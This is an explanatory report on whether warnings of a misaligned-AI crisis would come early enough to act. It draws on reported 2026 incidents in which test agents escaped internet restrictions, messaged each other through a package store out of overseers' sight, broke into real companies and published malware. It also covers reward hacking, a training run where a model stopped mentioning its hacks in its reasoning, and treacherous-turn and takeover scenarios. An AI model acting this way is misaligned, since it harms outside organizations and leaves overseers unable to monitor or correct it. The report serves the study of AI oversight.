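# Would a misaligned-AI crisis leave time to act between the first warning and the point of no return?

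## What are a warning, a point of no return and a usable window?

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend and would not accept. If such a system were becoming able to resist correction, people would have to notice the problem, work out what it meant, decide what to do and shut the system down while they still could. AI researchers disagree about whether there would be time. Optimists expect trouble to surface early and on a small scale. Others expect no clear alarm, or progress too fast for institutions to keep up, or warnings that people see and explain away. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because different writers use words like "warning" and "too late" to mean different things.

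### Misaligned AI and agents

An AI can be misaligned without malice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a harmless case from about a decade ago in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend.

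The same fault matters more in an agent, an AI model that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a computer or the internet. An agent with a skewed aim can delete files or break into a server, not just give a bad answer as a chatbot would. In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing agents for hacking ability when they got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for solutions to their test problems, and no human had directed the attack.

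Whether OpenAI lost control of those agents depends on the definition. This report uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably correct, contain or stop an AI system, but usage varies. Apollo Research, an organization that studies dangerous behavior in AI models, surveyed existing definitions and found that some require only a loss of reliable oversight, while others require that no clear path to regaining control remain. OpenAI lost control for some days in July under the looser definition, but never under the stricter one, since it stopped the tests and locked the main model away. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) deals with the ambiguity by grading severity, and reserves Level 5 for cases in which corrective measures no longer work.

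### Signals, warning shots and fire alarms

A signal is any observable event that should raise the estimated chance of a dangerous loss of control, whether or not anyone notices it. OpenAI's incident began with a small signal on May 12, two months before the break-in. An agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach, so it left a note asking other agents to upload the file. The note was in Artifactory, a store of software packages on OpenAI's network. Many agents could write to the store, but OpenAI had not intended them to exchange messages there. Other agents came across notes like it the next day, and the notes grew into a message board.

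That note was a signal from the moment it existed, even if nobody saw it or those who saw it didn't understand it. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity on the network. Staff traced the activity to agents using the store as a message board and advised that the test could continue. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed, and failed to act on, several of them.

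A warning shot is a bigger event, a failure that reveals a danger while the damage is still limited. The break-in itself is an example, and OpenAI called it a warning shot. The metaphor comes from soldiers and police, who often fire a warning shot as a last-ditch effort before escalation, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on loss of control. It fits AI imperfectly, because a soldier fires the shot to send a message, whereas after an AI failure people have to work out for themselves whether it was a warning and what it warned of.

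Some writers define a warning shot much more strictly. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander counts only a disaster or near-disaster that makes people as afraid of AI as they were of terrorism after 9/11 or of COVID in March 2020. Writing the month before the break-in, he put the chance of such an event coming in time at 50 percent. The break-in falls far short of that standard. So two people can agree about everything that happened and still disagree about whether the world has had its warning shot.

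In a 2017 essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the term "fire alarm" for a signal that makes everyone know that everyone else knows there is a danger, so that acting is no longer embarrassing. Office workers who smell smoke may each suspect a fire and still stay at their desks, because walking out alone looks foolish. When the alarm bell rings, they can all get up. The bell may add very little to what they know about the fire, since it could be a drill, but it changes what each of them knows about the others. A warning shot is evidence about the danger, and an event can be strong evidence without creating this shared knowledge.

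### The point of no return

The point of no return is harder to pin down than the first warning. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defined it as the day on which the people working to reduce AI risk "lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". Kokotajlo argued that this is the date that matters for planning, rather than the later day when AI systems are openly in charge, giving orders and commanding the police, which is how people tend to picture an AI takeover. The point of no return might come years before anyone deploys a superhuman AI, and the essay sketches ways it could pass before any AI held political power.

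Kokotajlo had career planning in mind. Someone choosing a long course of study to work on AI safety needs to know when such work will stop making a difference. If that happens in year four, a six-year degree will finish too late, even if the visible takeover comes in year ten. The essay quotes the philosopher Toby Ord making the same point about climate change, where effects lag so far behind their causes that the time to act can run out well before the harm arrives.

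"Day" is a simplification. Kokotajlo acknowledged that influence over the future might be lost gradually over several years, and that the loss might already have begun. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, he wrote that the point of no return would probably be an extended period. A later edit to the original essay distinguished points of no return caused by AI from those that a nuclear war or a pandemic might cause. This report covers only the first kind.

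Alexander instead defines the point of no return by what AI could do. It is the point at which humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that set out to eliminate humanity. The AI might be strong enough to do it at once, or AI might run so much of the government and economy that people could no longer coordinate to change course. Humanity could therefore pass this point and come to no harm. Alexander puts the chance that the first AIs past it would want to eliminate humanity at only 20 percent, given companies' current safety efforts.

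A deeper objection, raised by a reader in the comments on *The date of AI Takeover*, is that a point of no return exists only relative to a class of interventions. Suppose a one-kilogram ball is dropped from a great height. When it becomes too late to keep the ball from hitting the ground depends on what there is to stop it with. Suppose the only means is a net that breaks above a certain momentum. Ignoring air resistance, the ball gains 9.8 units of momentum (kilogram-meters per second) every second. For the same fall, a net that can take 49 units works only for the first five seconds, while one that can take 98 units works for the first ten.

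Kokotajlo agreed, and pointed out that the essay was about what "we" can do, meaning a particular group with a particular amount of influence. The critic replied that influence in the real world is so tangled that there is probably no identifiable point, just a long series of partial losses stretching back decades. Kokotajlo answered that the term refers to losses from the level of influence people have now, so earlier losses do not count. Another commenter suggested treating the point as a toy model, useful because it separates the moment when prevention fails from the moment when disaster strikes.

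The objection is correct, but a more careful definition meets it. The point of no return is the moment after which a given group of people, with the means they have, can no longer prevent the catastrophe. Anyone who uses the term therefore needs to say which group they mean. The moment can also change with the group's means, so a company can delay it by building a better off switch.

The point of no return can come at different times for different actors, as an invented case shows. Suppose a misaligned agent inside an AI company starts collecting the passwords it needs to copy itself, and on day 12 it copies itself onto rented servers elsewhere in the country. This is a rogue deployment, meaning that copies of an AI are running without the knowledge or permission of those responsible for it. Before day 12, the company could have stopped the agent by switching off its own machines. Afterward,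 the company can't stop the copies on its own, but its government can order every data center on its territory to shut them down. That would work until day 30, when copies start running abroad. A group of states acting together could still stop them until perhaps day 90, when the copies have spread to more machines than any joint shutdown could find. On day 20, then, it is too late for the company to stop the copies by itself, but not for the government.

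### The usable window

How long people have is the time from the signal to the point of no return. How long they need is the response lag, which has four parts. Noticing ends when some person becomes aware of the signal. Interpreting ends when someone who matters to the decision believes that it means danger and not, say, an ordinary bug. Deciding ends when a person with the authority to intervene gives the order, and carrying out ends when the system has actually stopped. The window is usable only if

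> time of point of no return − time of signal > noticing + interpreting + deciding + carrying out

Treating the four lags as a sequence is another simplification, because people go back and forth between them. For example, a committee that cannot decide will often ask for more interpretation. A usable window also does not guarantee a good result, since people can have enough time and waste it.

Fire engineers similarly compare the time before smoke and heat overcome the people in a building with the time those people need to get out. iTeh Standards' *Fire-safety engineering* describes a method that calculates the escape time from recognition, response and movement times, then requires a margin of safety. Designers have tended to concentrate on movement, but Purser (2003), in *ASET And RSET*, pointed out that the time before people start walking is often the larger part of the total, and that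 engineers often oversimplify or ignore the parts they understand less well. The same mistake with AI would be to measure how fast an operator can cut the power and ignore the days before anyone gives the order.

In climate science, Lenton, Rockström and colleagues define urgency as reaction time divided by the intervention time left (*Climate tipping points*, 2019). When the ratio exceeds one, they write, "we have lost control". They estimate that reaching net zero emissions will take 30 years at best, and argue that the time left to prevent some tipping points may already be close to zero. They add that people may still have some influence over how fast the damage then builds up, so an intervention to slow the damage could still work after it is too late to prevent the tipping point.

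In the invented case, the signal comes on day 0, when a log records the agent opening a password file it does not need.

| Who acts | Days available | Noticing | Interpreting | Deciding | Carrying out | Days needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 12 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 2 days to spare |
| Company, slower to interpret | 12 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 13 | 1 day late |
| Government | 30 | 10 | 8 | 14 | 5 | 37 | 7 days late |

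In the first row, the company succeeds. In the second, the engineers spend a week instead of four days on the theory that the log entry is a software fault, and the company is too late. Nothing else changes, and the order to shut down still takes only a day to carry out. In the last row, the government has more than twice as long as the company but does worse, because it hears of the problem later and takes longer to agree on what to do. These figures are made up and aren't evidence of how quickly real companies or governments move. But they show that greater power and a later deadline don't help if the lags grow by more than the extra time available.

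The left side of the inequality can also be negative. Suppose the agent leaves no trace in the logs until day 15. The first signal then comes three days after the company's point of no return, and the company would fail even if it could respond instantly. The government, whose deadline is day 30, would still have 15 days. A difference still works when the time left is zero or negative. A ratio like the one in the climate formula is undefined at zero, and below zero it turns negative and so wrongly passes the test.

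An optimist about timing believes that the inequality will hold for somebody with the power to act, and that they will act. This belief could be wrong in three ways. There may be no signal before the point of no return, for instance because of a treacherous turn, in which a misaligned AI behaves well while it is weak and acts on its own aims once it expects to succeed. There may be a signal but too little time to act on it. How much time there is depends heavily on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Or the signal may come with months to spare and people may still not respond, because they take it for a bug, or because they understand it but decide that they would lose too much by stopping.

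## Why do optimists expect problems to surface in time?

Optimists about warning time usually expect developers to make early mistakes that are small enough to survive and obvious enough to learn from. This involves two separate predictions. The first is that people will see a problem before the point of no return. The second is that they will see it early enough to act, and will then do so.

Three of the five main arguments for optimism support only the first prediction. If AI improves gradually, if its skills are uneven, and if many copies are running, some system will probably slip up where people can see it. But none of these conditions determines how long people will have to act afterward. The slow adoption of new technology is a reason to expect more time, and companies' interest in fixing visible faults is a reason to expect action.

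### Weaker systems should fail first

According to the continuity argument, if each generation of AI systems is only somewhat more capable than the last, any AI that could cause a catastrophe will have had predecessors that could cause a lesser accident. Faults in how developers train these systems should therefore appear in the weaker ones first.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel made this case in a 2020 interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Garfinkel argued against the "brain in the box" picture, in which one system with human-level abilities suddenly appears in a world much like today's, partly because science involves many tasks. Making better computer chips, for instance, requires designing the chips, building the factories, finding the materials and many other jobs. If AI takes over a few more of these each year, research will not switch from human to automated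 in any single year. Garfinkel put the chance of a really large jump below 10 percent, but called the figure somewhat made up.

If AI improves gradually, people can extrapolate from trends and prepare. They can also try safety methods on crude systems, see which methods stop working as the systems improve, and adjust. Garfinkel likewise expected clumsy attempts at deception to come before skilled ones. In one early case, a simulated robot gripper learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only looked as if it were handling the object.

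Gradual progress can still be fast, though. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expected AI to be "just another, faster step in the hyperbolic growth we are currently experiencing", and calls such trends "continuous, but fast". On the simplest hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the economy takes eight years to double, the next doublings take four years, two years, one year and six months. The curve has no break, but someone used to the eight-year pace would soon react far too late. Continuity is a reason to expect small failures before large ones, but the time between them could still be short.

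### Does a tenth of the ability do a tenth of the damage?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that danger will build up visibly. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), they argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to being human didn't get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Some abilities pay off only when they are nearly complete, so AIs that are still too weak to be dangerous might never do anything unambiguously alarming.

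They are right that nobody should count on damage progressing neatly from small accidents to medium-sized disasters. Garfinkel also took the evolutionary comparison seriously, and thought a good argument that AI development resembles the path from apes to humans would have been most likely to raise that estimate of a sudden jump.

But people can spot the fault without seeing even a tenth of the damage, just as an inspector can find a crack in a bridge before any part of it falls down. With AI, the fault would be a tendency, such as ignoring limits or misleading the people in charge, and a model can display it on a task where almost nothing is at stake. For no such evidence to appear, the tendency would have to stay absent or hidden in every generation until one that could win against humans, and then arrive together with the skill to conceal it. If the tendency and the skill both develop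 gradually, some generation should have the tendency and be bad at hiding it.

This is the best reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, and it shows that early evidence is likely, though not that it will be complete. Because a treacherous turn is possible, a weak model's good behavior is little evidence of how a stronger one will behave, and developers can't safely test that in advance.

The reply also weakens the second prediction. Early failures are survivable because they do little harm, which also makes them easy to ignore. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that AI systems had already lied, cheated and tried to escape in laboratory tests, though rarely and in contrived settings, and that the world had largely ignored this.

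### Overreach and early attempts

The second argument for optimism is that AI abilities are uneven, or "jagged". To take over, an AI would need many skills at once, including breaking into computers, hiding what it had done, planning over long periods and judging its own chances correctly. A system that is superb at breaking into computers but poor at judging its chances is likely to start a takeover that it can't finish. Staff might well catch an AI that breaks into a server but leaves its notes behind, even if they would never catch one that was excellent at every skill.

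Uneven progress in AI skills helps if systems learn to hack before they learn to conceal what they are doing, but hurts if concealment comes first. It can also produce a dangerous skill before anyone has prepared for it. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, prominent skeptics of sudden AI catastrophe, acknowledge in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that they underplayed this unevenness, or jaggedness, and as a result underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

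Optimists argue that AI companies run enormous numbers of copies of their models, and one premature attempt by any of them is enough to expose the problem. A misaligned AI might also have a motive to move early, even with a low chance of success, because waiting could leave it with a lower one. Developers often retrain or replace their models, so a model that waits until it is strong enough may no longer exist by then, or a rival system with different aims may have acted first.

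Suppose that each of *n* copies has a chance *p* of making a premature attempt, and that people notice any given attempt with chance *d*. If the copies act independently, the chance that people notice at least one attempt is

> 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ

If each of 50,000 copies has a one-in-10,000 chance of making an attempt and monitoring is perfect, the chance of noticing at least one attempt is over 99 percent. If people notice only one attempt in ten, that chance drops to 39 percent. These inputs are invented, but the drop shows how much the argument depends on monitoring.

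The argument depends even more on the AIs making decisions independently. Copies of one model have the same internal settings and may reason in the same way. If one copy decides to wait, the others may too, and in the extreme case 50,000 copies provide no more chances for a problem to surface than one. Models from different companies are more independent, but there are far fewer of them.

### What the test incidents of 2026 revealed

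The incidents of 2026 tested these arguments outside the laboratory. After OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, checked its own records for anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic added a fourth incident in September.

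All four happened in exercises built by an outside partner, in which a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

| Claude model | What it did | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, in four separate runs, and continued after recognizing that the company was real | Took login credentials and user data, and deleted records |
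| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package in a public repository while maintaining that it was in a simulation | Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and the model got into a security company's database |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems, then stopped on concluding that they were real | Unauthorized access |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | No worse than the other three, on a preliminary assessment |

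Nobody at Anthropic noticed any of these incidents when they happened. Staff began reading the records on July 23 because another company had reported a break-in. They suspended all hacking tests that day, and by the next day they had identified three incidents, the earliest from about three months before, in April. The first search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August, about seven months after it happened. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either, although the software repository's automatic defenses had removed the malicious package after about an hour.

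Kapoor and Narayanan recount that by mid-September, details had emerged of other OpenAI agents that misbehaved during evaluations. Some had used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and some had attacked a software repository to try to upload malware. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, also reported unauthorized actions by Mythos 5. In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

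Kapoor and Narayanan count the year's incidents as support for continuity. They point out that the misbehavior became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. The Anthropic cases fit this description well. Each involved a single copy of a model trying to complete its assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence. The company then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found nothing else as severe.

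Mythos 5's abilities are also uneven. It could get into a real security company's systems, yet it took the year 2026 on the computers' clocks as proof that its surroundings were staged.

Copies of one model can evidently behave differently in the same situation, which gives the argument from numbers some support. When Anthropic restarted the research model from various points in the record, the model kept attacking in most of the new runs, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

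Still, nobody was hiding these failures, and several went unnoticed for months. They are much weaker evidence about an AI that tries not to leave traces. The company's tests before release also gave no warning of misbehavior this serious. People saw the problem after it had reached outsiders' computers, and they had time to respond because the models weren't trying to do anything worse.

### Slow adoption and room for correction

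A year before the incidents, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguished inventing an AI method from building useful products with it and from getting people and organizations to change how they work. The last step takes longest, they argued, and for a technology as general as electricity it takes decades. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened the first central generating station, electric power had barely shown up in productivity figures. To benefit from it, factory owners had to rearrange their buildings around production lines and change how they hired, trained and managed workers.

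AI adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. The two authors had earlier reviewed about 50 uses of software to predict individuals' behavior, such as assessing criminal risk, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. More complex tools are hard to check. One for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

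This slowness gives people repeated chances to catch a bad system. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and have it redesigned long before anyone put it in charge of something important. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organizations generally require a technology to perform well on minor jobs before they trust it with major ones. They regard the risk of a treacherous turn as an engineering problem, which developers can work on by examining a model's internals, using other AI to detect deception, and putting further defenses outside the model.

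The argument depends on the danger coming mainly from AI in use, and on institutions holding back access until a system has earned it. The authors left military AI out of their analysis. They also treated adoption speed as something to keep measuring, because regulators could be too late to intervene if adoption is very rapid.

The incidents of 2026 seriously weakened the first premise because they happened while the agents were still being tested, without any hospital or bank having to adopt them. Kapoor and Narayanan now concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They have also singled out hacking as an urgent risk because agents can do it on their own.

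That concession limits the argument, because slow adoption lengthens the time to act mainly for harms that require somebody to give AI a role. It does much less for harms that an agent could cause from a test machine. A hospital may take ten years to let an AI choose treatments, and during those years people can find out what is wrong with it. But an agent with an internet connection wouldn't need the hospital to adopt it before attacking the hospital's computers.

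### Companies fix what they can see

The last argument is that companies have an incentive to correct faults, because those whose products visibly fail lose money, face regulators, or both. Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars as an example. Waymo had a reputation for caution and came out ahead. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its license and was due to shut down in 2025, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety contributed to these results.

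As a counterexample, they say that social media companies faced weaker pressure because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, whereas a car crash has an obvious culprit. The Anthropic incidents were closer to the social media case. The victims Anthropic contacted didn't know that an AI had been in their systems, so they couldn't have complained. The pressure to fix the fault came from OpenAI's disclosure and Anthropic's willingness to look.

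After looking into the incidents, Anthropic tightened its monitoring, set requirements for outside partners and added tests for the behaviors it had missed. Newer models also did better. According to Anthropic, in a simulated exercise modeled on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and for Opus 5. The company warned that simulated results may not carry over to the real world.

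But Anthropic's first diagnosis was wrong, or at least too generous. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently mistaken real targets for simulated ones. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward whatever let them continue. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One of Anthropic's new monitoring tools would have missed that incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated.

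Yudkowsky and Soares distrust this kind of correction. They argue that when an AI misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside. They contrast this with NASA's response to the 1967 fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. Engineers understood every component of the spacecraft and could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. Anthropic has done more than their description suggests, experimenting on the model's reasoning and searching its training data. But it found no definitive root cause, only some evidence that additional alignment training helps.

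An optimist can answer that engineers don't have to understand a fault to contain it. Kapoor and Narayanan put more faith in AI control, which means restricting and monitoring what agents can do, than in perfecting the models. They say that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic believes that properly isolated test environments would have prevented its own incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with AI's abilities if companies and governments invest in it. But Anthropic knew that its hacking tests were supposed to run without internet access, and neither the company nor its partner had checked carefully enough that they did.

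## Could a dangerous AI give no clear alarm?

The models in the 2026 incidents left evidence in plain view, and people still took months to find some of it. Even if people see evidence of danger, there might never be a moment when everyone accepts that it is time to act, as Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2017 essay on fire alarms. An AI might also hide signs of danger until it was too strong to stop, a possibility that the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the treacherous turn in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

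### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky based his essay on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had students answer a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Seventy-five percent of the students who were alone responded to the smoke, but only 10 percent did when they sat with two actors who pretended not to care. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even after the smoke was thick enough to make them cough.

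That last result is strange given how the lone students behaved. If three students each independently had a 75 percent chance of responding, all three would stay in their seats less than 2 percent of the time (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25). Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is very large. The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each person tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, and sees only other people looking calm.

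A fire alarm breaks this deadlock by making the danger common knowledge, so that everyone knows everyone else knows about it. Yudkowsky pointed out that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, and he couldn't recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. Yet people react faster to alarms than to smoke, so their hesitation when they see smoke must come mostly from fear of looking foolish rather than doubt that there is a fire.

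He suggested a way to check for the same fear about AI. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, will arrive within some number of years. Then imagine that everyone else agrees with you about the odds and about what to do. If that makes acting feel much easier, you weren't really hesitating because of the odds.

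### Why no milestone would settle the matter

Yudkowsky predicted that any sign of approaching AGI would be like the smoke, real evidence that people could always argue about. One reason is that impressive results change people's minds about the task as well as the machine. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned mostly that chess doesn't need general intelligence, and only a little about progress in AI. This will keep happening, because the first impressive tasks that machines manage tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated.

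Experts can't be relied on to give a clear warning either. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped achieve it. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. Most AI researchers know less about the leading AI project than Wright and Fermi did about theirs, and they tend to judge how far off a technology is by whether they themselves can see how to build it.

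Yudkowsky also doubted that experts' forecasts had much thought behind them. At one conference, after a panel had largely agreed that AGI was far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. In a survey of AI researchers, one group was asked when there would be a 50 percent chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was 121 years. Other respondents, asked about every task instead of every occupation, said 44 years. A reader partly defended the forecasts by pointing out that the first group had already given dates for a series of jobs, which may have pushed their final answer later.

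These are good arguments about when AGI will arrive, but they don't fully apply to warnings of misalignment. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server shows a fault directly, however many years away AGI is. Yudkowsky's reasoning applies to such an event only if people can also dispute what it shows. They can, and even Anthropic changed its mind about whether its own incidents were mainly operational failures.

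Another reader objected, more hopefully, that people leave a building when a fire alarm rings partly because they have practiced since childhood. Perhaps society could train itself the same way, by choosing a somewhat arbitrary AI advance beforehand and agreeing on how to react to it.

### After the insiders spoke up

AI companies have tried to set alarms of this kind, but even when a threshold is set in advance, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. In November 2026, METR, an independent organization that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI systems, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR concluded that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 was low, but that they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Anthropic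 had also updated the threshold since its previous risk report.

The embarrassment that Yudkowsky described has faded, though. Benton warned publicly in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that humanity might not survive the arrival of AI agents smarter than any person. Later in September, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing titled "Rogue AI" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). Cotra reported in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that a number of researchers and industry leaders now thought the risk of losing control was urgent enough to justify slowing AI development soon. Cotra attributed this to the year's incidents and an apparent acceleration in AI progress.

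People who work in AI can now say they see signs of danger without looking silly, but they still don't agree on how strong those signs are. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wrote that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify. Cotra proposed publishing far more of the underlying evidence, partly because this would create common knowledge between companies, which find it hard to share details privately with competitors.

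Some current arrangements make it harder for warning signs to become common knowledge. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four leading companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information. A withdrawal might itself have been a signal, but the public wouldn't have heard about it.

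It is hard to say whether 2026 proved Yudkowsky wrong, because he allowed that the signs might become so blatant "very soon before the end" that people would feel free to speak. The past year counts against his essay only if many years are still left. But he was right that no single achievement would serve as the alarm. He imagined skeptics in the last years pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and neither achievement caused general alarm when it came.

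### The treacherous turn

Bostrom describes how a dangerous AI could pass a safety test that seems sensible. Developers keep an AI in a closed environment, watch how it behaves, and release it only if it behaves well. Suppose the AI has aims they would not accept, and understands that they would retrain it or shut it down if they found out. While it is weak, its best strategy is to cooperate, so the developers see good behavior and give it more access. As it becomes more capable, it may behave even better, because it understands more about what they want to see. It stops cooperating when it expects to win.

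The test fails because a well-meaning AI and a patient hostile one would both pass it. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned and that aligned models always pass. If a misaligned model would pass only one time in ten, a pass cuts the chance of misalignment to about 1 percent. If it knows how to behave and would pass 95 times in a hundred, the chance after a pass is still 9.5 percent, and the developers have learned almost nothing.

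Bostrom also described a treacherous turn that involves no deceit. Suppose an AI aims to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful and pleasant. Later it becomes clever enough to discover that it could do this by putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Even a perfect lie detector would have found nothing in the early years, because the harmful plan had not yet occurred to the AI. A close study of its aim might have revealed the danger.

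Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also argue, in *Will there be warning shots?*, that superintelligences don't give warning shots. They say an AI able to kill everyone isn't the sort to make a clumsy mistake that leaves people a last chance to shut it down. They expect any useful warning to come from a much weaker AI, and worry that people will then draw lessons only about weak AI. For instance, if a terrorist tricked a model into helping with a bioweapon, a company could say that the solution was a smarter model that would have seen through the trick.

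### What an AI would need in order to wait

For a deliberate treacherous turn to come without warning, an AI's aims would have to stay stable while it waits. That is hard when developers keep retraining their models, and when a model may start each task with no memory of the last one. Bostrom pointed out that an AI might accept being shut down if it expected its replacement to have similar aims, which would solve part of the problem. But the AI would then have to predict the results of a training process that its own developers don't fully understand.

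It would also need to tell, almost every time, whether people were watching. It would need to keep its intentions out of everything that people or other AIs inspect, including its actions and any written reasoning. Finally, it would need to judge correctly when it could win. An AI that is too confident moves early and exposes itself, and one that is too cautious may be replaced before it moves. Mythos 5, the Claude model that treated a real company's systems as a simulation, would have failed badly both at telling when it was being watched and at judging when it could win.

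If the AI lacks any of these four abilities, people should get some sign of trouble. But the list describes a fully developed schemer, and an AI may gain the abilities at different times. The ability to hide things matters most for whether people get an early warning.

### Does harm or concealment come first?

People will see some incidents if misaligned models become able to do noticeable harm before they can conceal what they are doing, but may see none if the models learn to conceal it first. The table shows two invented series of models, both of which can defeat any human response by the sixth generation.

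| Generation | Harm from generation 2, concealment from generation 4 | Concealment from generation 2, harm from generation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing to notice | Nothing to notice |
| 2 and 3 | Visible incidents | Nothing to notice |
| 4 and 5 | Incidents stop | Nothing to notice |
| 6 | Takeover | Takeover |

The series in the last column is the worst case, but the middle one is worrying too. People get two generations of warnings, presumably try to fix the problem, and then see the incidents stop, which is exactly what they would see if the fix had worked.

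The dates are not fixed by nature. Concealment is always concealment from somebody, so better monitoring delays the generation at which it works.

The events of 2026 suggest that current models are around generations 2 and 3 of the middle column. These models did real damage and mostly didn't try to hide it. But a model with no long-term plan has no reason to hide anything, so researchers need to study concealment more directly.

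### How a model learned to keep quiet

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. The model could therefore avoid some of the penalty by not mentioning its hacks.

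The model increasingly hacked without mentioning it, according to Google's figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During the run, words related to hacking became 61 percent less common, while features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate, which is evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention it less.

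If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 percent, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. Hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while those it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would have seen a 10 percent drop, even though the total had risen.

This was one small run, and even at the end the model mentioned most of its hacks. Nothing in the figures suggests that it was planning anything. That makes the result troubling for the order of events, because it means ordinary training can teach a model to hide things before it has any aim that hiding would serve, and a later model with such an aim would already have the habit.

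In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) used the run to illustrate why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. They also reported that Gemini 4 Argon, a finished model, did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

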